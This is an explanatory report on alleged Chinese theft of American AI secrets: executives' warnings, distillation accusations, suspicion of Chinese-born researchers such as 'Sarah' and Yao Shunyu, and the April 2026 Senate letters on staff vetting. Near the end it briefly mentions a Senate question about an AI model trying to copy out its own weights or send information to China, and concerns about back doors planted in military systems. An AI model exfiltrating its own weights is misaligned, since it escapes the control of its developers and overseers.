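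Wang's remark about scholarships cast suspicion on many students whom nobody has accused of anything, though a charge of prejudice against Chinese people would be hard to support. He is the son of Chinese immigrants and grew up in Los Alamos, where both his parents were physicists at the laboratory that dismissed Wen Ho Lee. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he discussed how to prevent espionage without profiling immigrants.

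Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was more concerned with sabotage and hacking than with employees. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a country racing for dominance in AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage its projects. In October 2025, Schmidt told a technology conference that he worried about people hacking AI models (Mousicos, 2025, *Former Google CEO Warns About AI Hacking Vulnerabilities*).

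Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also worried about China but did not attribute its progress to theft. "I'm worried about China," he told reporters in August 2025, explaining that it could probably build computing capacity faster and that the competition also involved research and products (Malik, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress*). In February 2026, he described Chinese companies as "near the frontier" in some areas (eWeek, 2026, *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'*).

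OpenAI's conduct suggested more concern than Altman's remarks did. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened control of sensitive information and stepped up staff vetting. SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), linked the acceleration of this work to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed Washington and Wall Street that January. OODA Loop's summary mentioned biometric checks at the offices and quoted a person close to the security team, who said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". But OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which needs no insider, so biometric checks and staff vetting can't prevent it.

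Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, used suspicion of staff to argue for releasing models openly. A summary of his views on their firm's website, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), includes the claim that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". On this view, government support for closed models only held American companies back while Chinese open models spread. The summary cites no leak, and its only evidence is the presence of Chinese nationals, which makes this the clearest case of an industry figure treating citizenship as proof of disloyalty.

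### What one secret is worth

Amodei did not explain his figure of $100 million, but a hypothetical example shows how a secret could be worth that much. If a company is about to spend $1 billion training a model, and a researcher finds a way to train the same model with 10% less computing, the method saves $100 million. It may be only a changed formula in the training program.

The method saves less each year on a model of the same ability, but it could save more on newer models that cost more to train. At CFR, Amodei estimated that better methods cut the cost of producing a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost $250 million a year later, and the 10% saving would fall from $100 million to $25 million. After two years it would be $6.25 million. Amodei also said that spending on the newest models was growing something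 like tenfold a year. If the next run costs $10 billion and the method still works at that size, the saving is $1 billion.

If costs fall fourfold in a year, they fall by 10% in about four weeks (4^(−t) = 0.9 gives t ≈ 0.076 years, or 28 days), so a thief who takes one method that cuts costs by 10% gains about a month. Matching the whole year's progress would take about thirteen such methods used together, since 0.9^13 ≈ 0.25. A single $100 million secret therefore gives a rival little, but a spy who passed on every new method for years could eliminate the part of the American lead that comes from better methods.

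The thief may also save less money than the victim. A 10% saving on DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of about $6 million would be $600,000, though Amodei thought the $6 million figure misleading because DeepSeek, like its American rivals, had spent far more on research around the model. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips would probably care more about computing than money. Using 10% less computing per model would let it do 11% more training on the same chips.

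### Whether theft would decide the race

War on the Rocks made the strongest version of the claim, that China would gain a "strategic monopoly on global power" if it developed advanced AGI first, and that it might do so more or less on its own or through espionage and sabotage. Aschenbrenner had argued along similar lines. But theft would be decisive only if China could steal what it lacks, which Anthropic's own testimony identified as chips. Stolen methods help a developer get more out of its chips but do not replace them.

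Stolen weights come closer than stolen algorithms to replacing chips, because the computing needed to train the model has already been done. Amodei told Schneider that running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be "substantially more difficult" because its makers had tuned it to their own machines. If costs do fall fourfold a year, a stolen model would also soon be outdated, and a state that relied on theft would have to keep stealing.

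China may not be trying to win the race that American executives have in mind. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants its models to reach as many users as possible. He noted that China blocks American AI services and had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. He put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. Until recently, he said, China had limited reasons to steal AI, but the best models now help hackers find weaknesses in software. He gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released to the public, and said that if China wants to know what it can do, "they have to steal it".

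One common objection to the idea that theft explains Chinese progress or could decide the AI race is that engineers with the same problem often find the same answer, so a Chinese method that resembles an American secret may not have been stolen. Amodei gave an example. After the first American export controls in 2022, Nvidia made a chip for China, the H800, that passed data to other chips more slowly. DeepSeek reportedly used it, and Amodei said Anthropic had also noticed early on that there were ways to train a model around the limitation. Another objection is that Chinese researchers can learn from openly published work. In a July 2025 conversation at the Hoover Institution, the political scientist Amy Zegart said that Chinese and American researchers were learning from each other's work, and that the American companies had become the secretive ones.

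The reply is that a thief skips the failed experiments. Finding a method independently takes months of trial runs on scarce chips, and knowing which approaches fail is valuable in itself. This is true, so theft does cause damage, but the damage is limited to the work it saves. If Chinese engineers would have found a method within three months anyway, stealing it gains them three months at most.

The objection that some knowledge cannot be copied from a file is weaker now than it was a few years ago. Lohn's example is the machine that prints the finest patterns on chips, which is hard to build even from stolen designs and harder to keep running without engineers who have decades of experience. Training a large model also takes a good deal of unwritten skill. But a secret that takes up a few lines of code depends on such skill much less than a machine does, and Chinese engineers who can build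 near-frontier models already have much of it. People can also legally take know-how to China, as the researchers who moved there did. And companies now write down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, which Lohn warned makes it possible for hackers to steal.

The third objection comes from Amodei himself. At CFR he called DeepSeek the first Chinese company able to go "toe to toe" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in engineering innovation, and he said its low costs fit the trend he expected. He told Schneider that its work contained "some important innovations", that its staff seemed talented, and that his first hope was that they would come to work in the United States, at Anthropic or another company. On that assessment, theft is not needed to explain DeepSeek's success. Defenders of the warnings can answer that a skilled company is best able to use a stolen method,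 and that Amodei never offered DeepSeek as proof of theft. That answer defends Amodei's remark, which was only about what "may" be happening, but not Wang's claim that espionage was the reason for China's parity. Amodei was better placed than Wang to judge a rival's engineering, and he credited DeepSeek's engineers.

Theft of algorithmic secrets would most likely shorten the American lead in AI by weeks or months at a time, which could matter a great deal if the lead is only half a year. But nobody has publicly shown that a stolen secret has helped any Chinese company build a model.

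### What the speakers had to gain

All these speakers had interests at stake. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, and its plan that warned of theft also urged the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. Wang told Ryan that China was outspending the United States twelve to one on data. Scale AI sold data, and the Defense Department was among its customers. Fortune (2020), discussing an earlier round of Schmidt's warnings, noted that he had invested in AI start-ups and had a "huge holding" in Alphabet, Google's parent company. OpenAI had reason to say that DeepSeek had copied it, because investors might otherwise ask why American models cost so much.

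The executives' interests are a reason to ask for evidence that does not depend on their word, and they offered little such evidence of stolen algorithmic secrets. Their warnings may still be true. The people who know most about attacks on AI companies work at those companies, so a witness without an interest would be hard to find. Some of the executives' interests also discourage such warnings. A chief executive who says that thieves may be succeeding is admitting to customers and investors that his own security may have failed. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, which Chhabra said went against its near-term profit. Lohn proposed that Congress demand assurances that the companies can protect their technology before it gives the industry energy, financing or relief from regulation.

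### From spies to distillation

In 2026 the companies' public complaints were mostly about distillation. OpenAI and Microsoft had already accused DeepSeek of copying ChatGPT within weeks of R1's release. Amodei would not say at the time whether they were right, because he had not looked closely at the evidence. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI repeated its charge in a letter to the House committee on China, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, made similar accusations against three Chinese companies. It also reports that on 6 April OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would share information about such attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

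The government followed on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that they used proxy accounts to avoid detection, and that Kratsios promised to share intelligence about them with the companies. His offer addressed the copying of models, whereas Amodei had asked a year earlier for the government's help against people stealing a few lines of code.

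Some security specialists thought Washington had become too interested in distillation. Wilson and Uren (2026) said in a July podcast, *Chipping away at Chinese AI risks*, that there were better ways to stay ahead of China than "overindexing on distillation".

The subject probably changed for practical reasons. Distillation leaves traces in a company's own records, such as large numbers of accounts asking systematic questions, so the company can count the queries and name a culprit. An insider who memorises a method may leave no trace. A company that does catch one may prefer to settle the matter quietly, since publicity would embarrass it and a mistaken accusation could end in court.

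Much of the language of espionage carried over to accusations about distillation. The institute called the distillation campaigns "industrial espionage", and Chhabra said they extracted trade secrets. But distillation doesn't copy a model's methods, so it poorly explains the loss of the secrets Amodei described at CFR. Lohn told the commission it was uncertain whether distillation counts as economic espionage or whether hacking and copyright laws forbid it.

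The companies' silence about insiders is weak evidence that they have found few. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying hard for protection from China, and a proven spy on the staff would have helped their case. But they also had strong reasons to keep quiet, and they could not have reported an insider they hadn't detected. Tromblay, writing about American industry in general in November 2025, still considered insiders the most damaging route for theft. The distillation complaints further weaken the argument that Chinese success is evidence of Chinese spies.

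Anthropic accused three companies in China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, whereas earlier warnings had left suspicion to fall on Chinese-born staff in general.

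## How Chinese-born researchers and tech workers responded

Some of the people suspected had no part in the argument. In January 2025 Business Insider published *Silicon Valley's new Red Scare* (Sun, 2025), Jasmine Sun's feature about a Chinese woman whom people on X had accused of spying after a party. Eight months later Yao Shunyu, a researcher from China, resigned from Anthropic, partly because of how the company had described his country. Few others have spoken under their own names.

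### The accusation against "Sarah"

A woman whom Sun calls Sarah excused herself from a conversation with a man at an AI party in San Francisco because it became unpleasant and she felt uncomfortable. He then wrote on X about the young woman who had walked up to him at "an AI thing in SF". The post drew millions of views, and other guests joined in the speculation.

Under the post, one man wrote that she "was from Beijing and had a very posh accent". A guest was glad that someone else had been suspicious too. Another could not "dismiss the idea that she was CCP" and thought a plausible risk was reason enough to keep her out.

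These remarks are about who Sarah seemed to be, not anything she did. The only detail anyone could check was wrong, because she comes from a different part of China. A posh accent might suggest a rich family or an expensive school, but many Chinese people who can afford to study abroad have similar accents. The guests' agreement is weak evidence, since people who share a stereotype tend to have the same hunch. A rule that excludes anyone who might plausibly be a spy would exclude every Chinese guest, because nobody can show that a stranger is not a spy.

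Curiosity about other people's work would not have been much better evidence. Suppose that one guest in 1,000 at such parties is a spy, and that every spy asks people what they are working on. If 90% of the innocent guests ask too, a guest who asks has about a 0.11% chance of being a spy, up from 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but almost everyone at an AI party does ask. Only behaviour that is rare among ordinary guests, such as offering money for documents, would be good evidence of spying.

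Sarah told Sun that "everyone knows" about the encounter. She stopped going to networking events because she "just wanted this thing to die down". People in San Francisco find jobs, co-founders and investors at such events, so staying away could do considerable harm to her career. She also had no way to clear her name. The judge in Wen Ho Lee's case eventually apologised to him, but nobody had charged Sarah, so no court could acquit her. Answering the post under her own name would have spread the accusation further.

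Neither Sun nor any other reporter could have proved that Sarah had no link to the Chinese state. But the reasons the accusers gave would have applied to thousands of other people.

Others Sun interviewed had met the same suspicion in person. One woman recalled a man who told her that he worked for a nuclear-related company and could not share anything with her, and who asked whether she was looking at his phone. Some had started to hide where they came from. One woman plays down her Chinese accent and cultural identity, and Sarah recognised the feeling. Many Chinese founders were also saying less about their nationality. "We work for no government," one said. Several people spoke of a "double bind", because keeping quiet about one's background is also risky. A colleague who discovers it later may wonder why it was hidden.

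### Sun's argument against public accusation

In *spy mania!*, a jasmi.news newsletter post about her article, Sun wrote that "there are probably Chinese spies in Silicon Valley", along with Russian spies and others, and that it isn't xenophobic to suggest it. But she objected to people using social media to accuse random Chinese people of spying, which she saw as a failure to learn the lesson of McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in 1950s America.

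She also thought it self-defeating, even for someone who cares only about American progress in AI. She argued that the United States does not produce nearly enough AI talent, and that some teams at AI companies have no US passport holders. Talented Chinese people were already turning down AI jobs or having to go back to China because of visa problems. Once there, they would help foreign companies without stealing anything.

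If the imaginary lab dismissed everyone of Chinese origin to get rid of its ten spies, the 370 honest colleagues would leave knowing its methods, and many would look for work in China. The dismissals could easily transfer more knowledge than the spies had.

The argument that security measures would drive away talent is weaker against narrower measures. Aschenbrenner wanted close vetting for the few dozen people who know the details of a breakthrough, and a company could lose a few of them and still gain from the security. Sun called discrimination by nationality "an extremely blunt tool to a highly specific problem", but she did not say in the post what narrower tool she would use. Kaushik, whom she interviewed for Business Insider, considered blanket bans on foreign nationals counterproductive and pointed to rules that deny visas to students from particular universities tied to the Chinese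 military. Such rules still exclude people whose only link to the military is having studied at one of those universities, but they don't depend on where someone was born.

A party guest with a real reason to suspect someone can report it to the FBI or a company security team, either of which can investigate without publicizing the suspicion to millions of people.

In a footnote, Sun questioned the word "spy". She wrote that Silicon Valley engineers break confidentiality agreements and use what they learned from former employers "every day", and that the region's freedom to change jobs is part of what makes it inventive. Most Chinese spy cases looked similar to her, with people seeking money rather than state secrets. The law also distinguishes economic espionage from ordinary trade secret theft. But a company that has lost a method to a Chinese competitor is no better off if the thief only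 wanted money, and Beijing may end up with the method either way. Sun's distinction matters more for the accused. Someone who took files to a start-up has committed a crime, but calling her a spy also implies that she is a traitor or an enemy agent, and it encourages people to look for others like her.

### Suspicion of Asian women

A dance partner at a bar called one of Sun's sources a "honeypot", a spy who uses sex or romance to get secrets. Sun had also seen many posts on X saying that an attractive Chinese woman who talks to you is probably a spy. She begged her readers to "be normal to Asian women".

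In October 2025, The Times of London reported that Chinese and Russian women were waging "sex warfare" on Silicon Valley. Its main named source was James Mulvenon of the consultancy Pamir, who had worked on Chinese espionage for years. He said he was getting a great many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from the same type of attractive young Chinese woman. He also said that the organisers of a Virginia conference on the risks of Chinese investment had turned away two Chinese women who tried to get in. An unnamed former counterintelligence official described a Russian woman who had married an American aerospace engineer.

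The evidence for a campaign was thin. Fraudsters and salespeople also send LinkedIn requests with attractive photographs, and the person behind the profile may not be a woman or Chinese. Consulting websites that the Justice Department seized in 2026 suggest that Chinese spies do approach people online, but those sites offered paid research rather than romance. Chinese businesspeople have obvious reasons to attend a conference on Chinese investment. The only marriage in the story was between a Russian woman and a man who did not work in AI.

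The Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California. 'They will try anything'* (2026) retold two better-documented but older cases from politics and counterintelligence. According to declassified FBI interviews, a California congressman told investigators in 2015 that he had slept with Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese spy. Katrina Leung, a businesswoman whom the FBI had recruited as an informant in the early 1980s, had a long sexual relationship with her FBI handler, during which investigators concluded she passed secrets to China. Prosecutors charged her in 2003 with taking national security documents, but she pleaded guilty only to lesser charges. The men in both cases had power or access that China would have wanted, so the method is real, but neither case makes it likely that a young woman who talks to an engineer at a party is using it.

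James Gaylord, a retired FBI supervisor, warns California's technology executives that if they are rich, balding and fifty, and a 25-year-old woman finds them hilarious, she is interested in what they have access to. The warning is crude, but it prompts executives to consider their own position and does not depend on anyone's origin.

The subject returned in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chipmaker Nvidia, admitted to an extramarital affair amid allegations that he had been involved with a Chinese spy. He later resigned. The Justice Department has not found sufficient evidence that the woman was a spy, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal*. Some people on social media shared a collage of chief executives with their Asian wives and girlfriends, as if those women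 were suspects too.

April Moh, a board member of the civil rights group Stand with Asian Americans, told the news agency how suspicion had reached ordinary workplaces. She said colleagues had questioned women in technology about the security of their laptops when they visited China, and someone had jokingly asked another woman, "So, are you a spy?" Checking laptops that go to China is a reasonable precaution, and many companies do it for everyone. But if colleagues question only Asian women, they are acting on suspicion rather than a security rule, and a white engineer could take an unprotected laptop to Beijing without anyone asking about it.

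May-lee Chai, a professor at San Francisco State University who has written about the treatment of Asian women, traced the stereotype to the 19th century. The Page Act of 1875 restricted immigration from "any Oriental country" and barred women who came for prostitution. Chai said officials presumed Chinese women were coming for that reason. By the early 20th century, Hollywood had made the Asian seductress and spy a stock character. This history explains why strangers at a party can reach the same conclusion so quickly, though it does not show that any particular modern suspicion is false.

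### Anthropic's policy on Chinese-owned companies

Yao Shunyu's complaint was about his own employer, Anthropic. The company already refused to sell in China, but companies based there could still get access to Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* closed that route on 4 September 2025. The company now also refuses any organisation controlled by owners in a country where it does not sell, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company therefore loses access, but a San Francisco start-up with Chinese founders and American investors presumably keeps it.

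Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, that these companies' use of Claude might help the Chinese military, and that they might distil Anthropic's models and then compete with American companies. Anthropic referred to customers from "adversarial nations like China" when it described the loophole.

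An executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Semafor described it as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but Anthropic's own terms already did so. The new part was restricting customers based on who owned them. TRT World quoted an observer who more carefully called the policy the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company. Anthropic also stood to gain from it, because some of the customers it gave up were competitors or belonged to competitors.

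The wording was familiar in Washington. The Commerce Department's rules list China as a "foreign adversary", alongside countries such as Russia and Iran, and a company explaining a security measure to the US government could hardly avoid such language. But "foreign adversary" is a legal category for governments, while "adversarial nation" can easily sound like a description of a people, particularly to someone from that country.

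The argument about Chinese law may have been harder to accept than the phrase. Anthropic wrote that these companies would find it difficult to resist Beijing whatever "the personal preferences of the individuals" who worked for them. This doesn't question the individuals' good faith, but people who distrust Chinese-born staff reason the same way. They say that an engineer with parents in China may be perfectly loyal and still have no choice. Anthropic's policy applied the argument only to customers, not employees, but a Chinese national on its staff could see how it might extend to him.

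### Yao Shunyu's resignation

Yao had joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024, after a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford and a postdoc at Berkeley that officially lasted two weeks. He worked on reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results, and helped make Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned on 19 September 2025, fifteen days after the announcement, and started at Google DeepMind on 29 September.

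In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, posted on his personal website, Yao (2025) explained why he left Anthropic. He attributed about 40% of the decision to his strong disagreement with "the anti-china statements Anthropic has made", especially the recent announcement that used the phrase "adversarial nation". He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the phrase, but did not think there was a way for him to stay. He called the remaining 60% "more complicated" and said he could not explain it because most of it involved internal information. He also wanted experience at more than one company. He still thought Anthropic was one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI.

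Nobody can check the forty per cent figure, and its meaning is unclear. He may have meant that he would have stayed without the statements, or that he would have left a little later. The dates suggest that the announcement was not his only reason for leaving. In a 2026 interview he said he chose his next job around August or September 2025, so he may have been thinking of leaving before Anthropic published its policy. That is consistent with his post, in which he objected to several statements and singled out one. His belief about his colleagues is also a guess, although he had worked with them for a year and had no need to be generous when he left.

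Anthropic does not seem to have answered Yao in public. The closest thing to a reply came in December, when Tarun Chhabra told senators that the contest was between systems of government, not peoples. Yao might have taken less offence if the September announcement had said this. It would not have removed any objection he had to the treatment of China as an enemy, and his post does not make clear whether that was his main complaint.

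Chinese state media quickly took up the story. The Global Times ran a report that the Canadian site 51.ca reprinted as *“强烈反对”公司反华言论,姚顺宇宣布跳槽* ("'Strongly opposed' to his company's anti-China remarks, Yao Shunyu announces a job move"). The newspaper included his remark about his colleagues, but it said Anthropic had called China a hostile country in internal documents, although the phrase had appeared on the company's public website. It also contrasted Anthropic with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. Chinese employees who criticise an American company can expect Beijing to use their criticism, which gives them another reason to be cautious.

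Yao is hard to describe as a partisan for Chinese AI. He told the Chinese interviewer Xiaojun in early 2026 that he chose not to join a Chinese company when he left Anthropic, mainly because he wanted to learn something different. The English transcript, sozai.app's *Yao Shunyu*, is a machine translation, so his exact words are uncertain, but the sense is clear. He called distillation an open secret. He said that training a model directly on large amounts of Claude's output was bad business ethics and intellectually rather foolish, because it showed that a company did not know what it wanted to do. He was more interested in subtler methods, such as using another company's model to judge the answers of one's own, which he considered a commercial grey area.

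Yao was also careful with his former employer's secrets. When Xiaojun asked several times why Claude had become so good at writing code, he told her the reason was purely technical but he could not say what it was. He said that in principle staff may not disclose anything internal even after they leave, although in practice people use their judgement and keep to what is already public. He happily described the atmosphere among the staff, the size of his team and how long Claude 3.7 had taken to train. He took whatever general skill he had gained at Anthropic to Google, the rival that hired him.

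People often confuse him with another Yao Shunyu, whose name has a different last character in Chinese. The other Yao studied computer science at Tsinghua and then at Princeton, and left OpenAI for the Chinese technology company Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist. The two were in the same year at Tsinghua and are friends. Confusing them can give the false impression that one man left an American company in protest at its attitude to China and went home to work for a Chinese one.

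### Why few others have spoken

Yao was unusually free to speak. He has said that he has "no mentor nor old friends in this industry" and therefore criticises whomever he likes, according to Tech Buzz China's profile *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026). He also had a new job by the time he published. The Global Times article mentioned a former OpenAI employee who asked for anonymity and told the South China Morning Post that some technical staff from China and other countries were uneasy about OpenAI's statements too.

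Immigration status is one likely reason to avoid a public quarrel about loyalty, since people whose right to work depends on an official's view of the risk have little to gain from one. On internet forums for Chinese nationals, Sun found people anxious about long visa delays. In October 2024 a machine learning engineer in the Bay Area wrote of "feeling panicked" even though the job involved "no core AI research". The next month a doctoral student had been waiting more than 130 days, and the university, which had already deferred the student's place once, would not do so again. Neither post was about an accusation of spying.

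Victor Shih, a political scientist who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese people at California companies already felt targeted, and that some complained of missing promotions as a result. Such complaints are hard to test, since a manager who passes someone over out of suspicion is unlikely to write that down. Sun also discussed a survey in which Michael Cerny and Rory Truex asked American foreign policy professionals about China. Roughly a quarter reported pressure at work to sound more hawkish than they were, and many feared that others would think them naive or compromised by their ties to China. Respondents who were younger, female or not white felt this more. An engineer born in China would presumably find it no easier to discuss the country than people who do so for a living.

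People who think the spying is serious have reasons to keep quiet too. The Stanford Review's *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, a 2025 investigation by a conservative student newspaper, drew on more than a dozen interviews and concluded that China was running a widespread effort to gather intelligence at the university. Most of the professors, students and specialists interviewed would not give their names because they feared retaliation from both the CCP and Stanford's academic community. Anonymous testimony is hard to assess, and companies publish far less than universities do. Still, a Chinese-born researcher who argued for tighter security would face both dangers. Beijing might put pressure on the researcher's relatives, and colleagues might think the researcher had sided with the accusers.

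That may be why Chinese-born staff at AI companies seem to call publicly for tighter security so rarely. This doesn't mean they all oppose it. They have more to lose than most from a real spy at their company, because the spy's arrest would cast suspicion on all of them.

Shih took a middle position. Companies had been "way too lax", he said in November 2026, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon claimed that Chinese spies worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Shih wanted many new measures to protect the companies' property, all applied without regard to race or nationality. He also warned that a witch hunt would drive innocent scientists to China, where they might develop the technology that replaces America's. Shih said that spies find it easier to hide in California because so many Chinese and Asian American people live there. This is consistent with his call for neutral measures, because knowing where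 spies choose to live does little to identify which residents are spies. A company that logs every download can catch a spy without guessing who it is.

### Whether Chinese researchers are leaving

Shih thought the flight of scientists to China was "somewhat happening now". Sun reported that many Chinese tech workers were reconsidering their future in America, and one woman she wrote about went back in December 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was born in Taiwan, defended Chinese talent at a company conference in Washington in October 2025. Semafor's *Nvidia’s Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference* reported him saying that half of the world's AI researchers came from China and that the United States could "absolutely" fall behind. Huang also had a commercial reason to want friendlier relations, because Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China.

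Some well-known people have moved to Chinese companies. Besides the Yao who joined Tencent, Wu Yonghui left a senior post at Google to lead the AI model team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. But researchers can have good reasons to move that are unrelated to suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that ten years ago, someone who wanted to work on the best models had few opportunities in China. Now they can do that work there in their own language, close to their family.

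The best test of whether Chinese AI researchers are leaving the United States en masse is a sample of 100 at American institutions, 87 of whom stayed for six years. That implies a loss of about 2.3% a year. Three of the 13 who left went to countries other than China. Historically, around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed in the long term, so the rate has hardly changed. With only 100 people in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but even 79% would be far from an exodus. Other studies, across many disciplines, have found a sharp rise in departures, so AI may be an exception, perhaps because American companies pay AI researchers so well.

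Those who left were few but important. They included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, as well as another founder, two leaders of AI work at large Chinese technology companies and five professors at top Chinese universities.

The data also have limits, particularly for AI companies. The researchers had all published at a leading conference by 2019, and many were well established before the warnings began. The leading companies now publish much less, so a similar sample today would miss many of their staff. Yao wrote that people doing core research no longer write papers. He would count as having stayed, since he moved from one American employer to another. The data also don't cover whether the researchers who stayed have stopped going to parties.

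The change is clearer among researchers who never came to the United States. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 56% of researchers with a Chinese undergraduate degree were at American institutions. MacroPolo did not publish the same figure for 2022, but its other numbers allow an estimate. American institutions employed or taught 42% of that year's top researchers, and 38% of those were of Chinese origin, so about 16% of all top researchers were both of Chinese origin and at American institutions (0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 0.16). Researchers of Chinese origin made up nearly half of the total, so about a third of them were in the United States.

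The same calculation for 2019 also gives 16% (0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 0.16). Over those three years, Chinese-origin researchers in America kept the same share of the world's best, while the share of Chinese-origin researchers in all countries grew from 29% to almost half. Nearly all of that growth took place outside the United States, mostly in China. America had not lost its existing researchers, but it was getting a much smaller part of the new ones.

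Suspicion is only one possible cause. American visa restrictions began in 2018 and the pandemic closed borders in 2020, both before anyone warned of spies at OpenAI, and Chinese universities and companies were improving over the same period. The number of Chinese students at American universities has fallen by more than 25% from its peak in 2019–20, according to Semafor, but most of those students were not going to work in AI. However, several Chinese engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that US customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues, and such stories probably spread quickly in China.

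Sheehan and Zhuang finished their count at the end of 2025, so it does not capture any effect of the letters that senators sent to AI companies in April 2026.

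## The April 2026 Senate letters and how AI companies vet staff

On 29 April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana, wrote to the heads of nine American AI companies, asking how each company guarded against Chinese spying and how many Chinese nationals it employed. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had held a hearing on Chinese theft a week earlier. Macias (2026), in *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*, reported that, according to a former CIA officer, the engineer later used the technology to build a company.

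The letters went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, and to two start-ups whose founders had left OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. The wording was identical apart from the companies' names. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, which broke the story, gave 20 May as the deadline for written answers. The standard text in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) gives 26 May.

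### The evidence and the questions

As evidence about people inside AI companies, the senators cited the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom they described as a Chinese national, and "an April 2025 report" that they did not name. They cited the report for the claims that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy, that the Communist Party intimidates Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on advanced AI, and that those with relatives or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable. One conviction can't show how common such theft is, so the case for asking about nationality rested mostly on the report.

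The senators first asked how each company handled "personnel vetting, insider threat detection, and ongoing monitoring" for people with privileged access. Later they asked how many people could reach the model weights, directly or indirectly, and how that number had changed. They asked for the same figures for "PRC nationals" (citizens of the People's Republic of China), and how many of them the company employed in total. They also asked which roles, if any, a company considered "so sensitive that PRC nationals are not permitted to hold them".

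The remaining questions were about weaknesses common to AI companies, whether each company believed it could keep its weights from China, and what help it wanted from Congress. Two concerned when a company would notify the government, one about theft by people and the other about an AI model that tried to copy out its own weights or send information to China. *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, from Banks's office and the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised the questions in general terms and left out the count of Chinese nationals, which Axios quoted.

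That count would have been a poor measure of the danger the senators described. It would have included a Chinese national with no family left in China but missed a naturalised American whose parents live in Chengdu, where Beijing could threaten them. At a start-up with a few dozen staff, an answer of "two" would also nearly identify the people counted. The senators did not ask what a company does for an employee whose family Beijing has threatened, although their letter dwelt on such threats. Such an employee needs to be able to tell someone at work without losing her job, and a company that makes this safe would probably hear of more approaches than one that only counts its Chinese nationals.

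### Replies and follow-up

None of the nine companies seems to have published a reply. They may have answered in private, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its staff would help spies. A list of roles closed to Chinese nationals could also have been an admission of illegal discrimination, unless export rules or a government contract required the restrictions.

IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reported that in October Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, about the risk that compromised employees could steal weights, reveal military uses of AI or plant back doors in systems used by American forces. He did not cite any new case of espionage. He wanted the Pentagon to ask the companies what counterintelligence measures they had, which assets they considered most sensitive and how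 they controlled employees' access. Much of this repeated what he had asked the companies in April, so either their answers had not satisfied him or he thought the Pentagon would get fuller ones. He acknowledged that the leading companies had their own security programmes but argued that they could not deal with the threat alone.

The Pentagon has some leverage because it buys the companies' models. Apollo Research (2025), a British AI safety organisation, pointed out that the defence act for 2026 already required the department to draw up a security framework covering, among other things, insider threats. In a clip on Fox, Banks described a further provision he had worked on with Democrats that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. While discussing it, he also brought up Chinese nationals at AI companies.

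Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, drafted a similar provision that focuses on the conduct of employees and foreign adversaries, without reference to where employees came from. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), defines reportable incidents to include any attempt by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information through "insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations, or other deceptive means".

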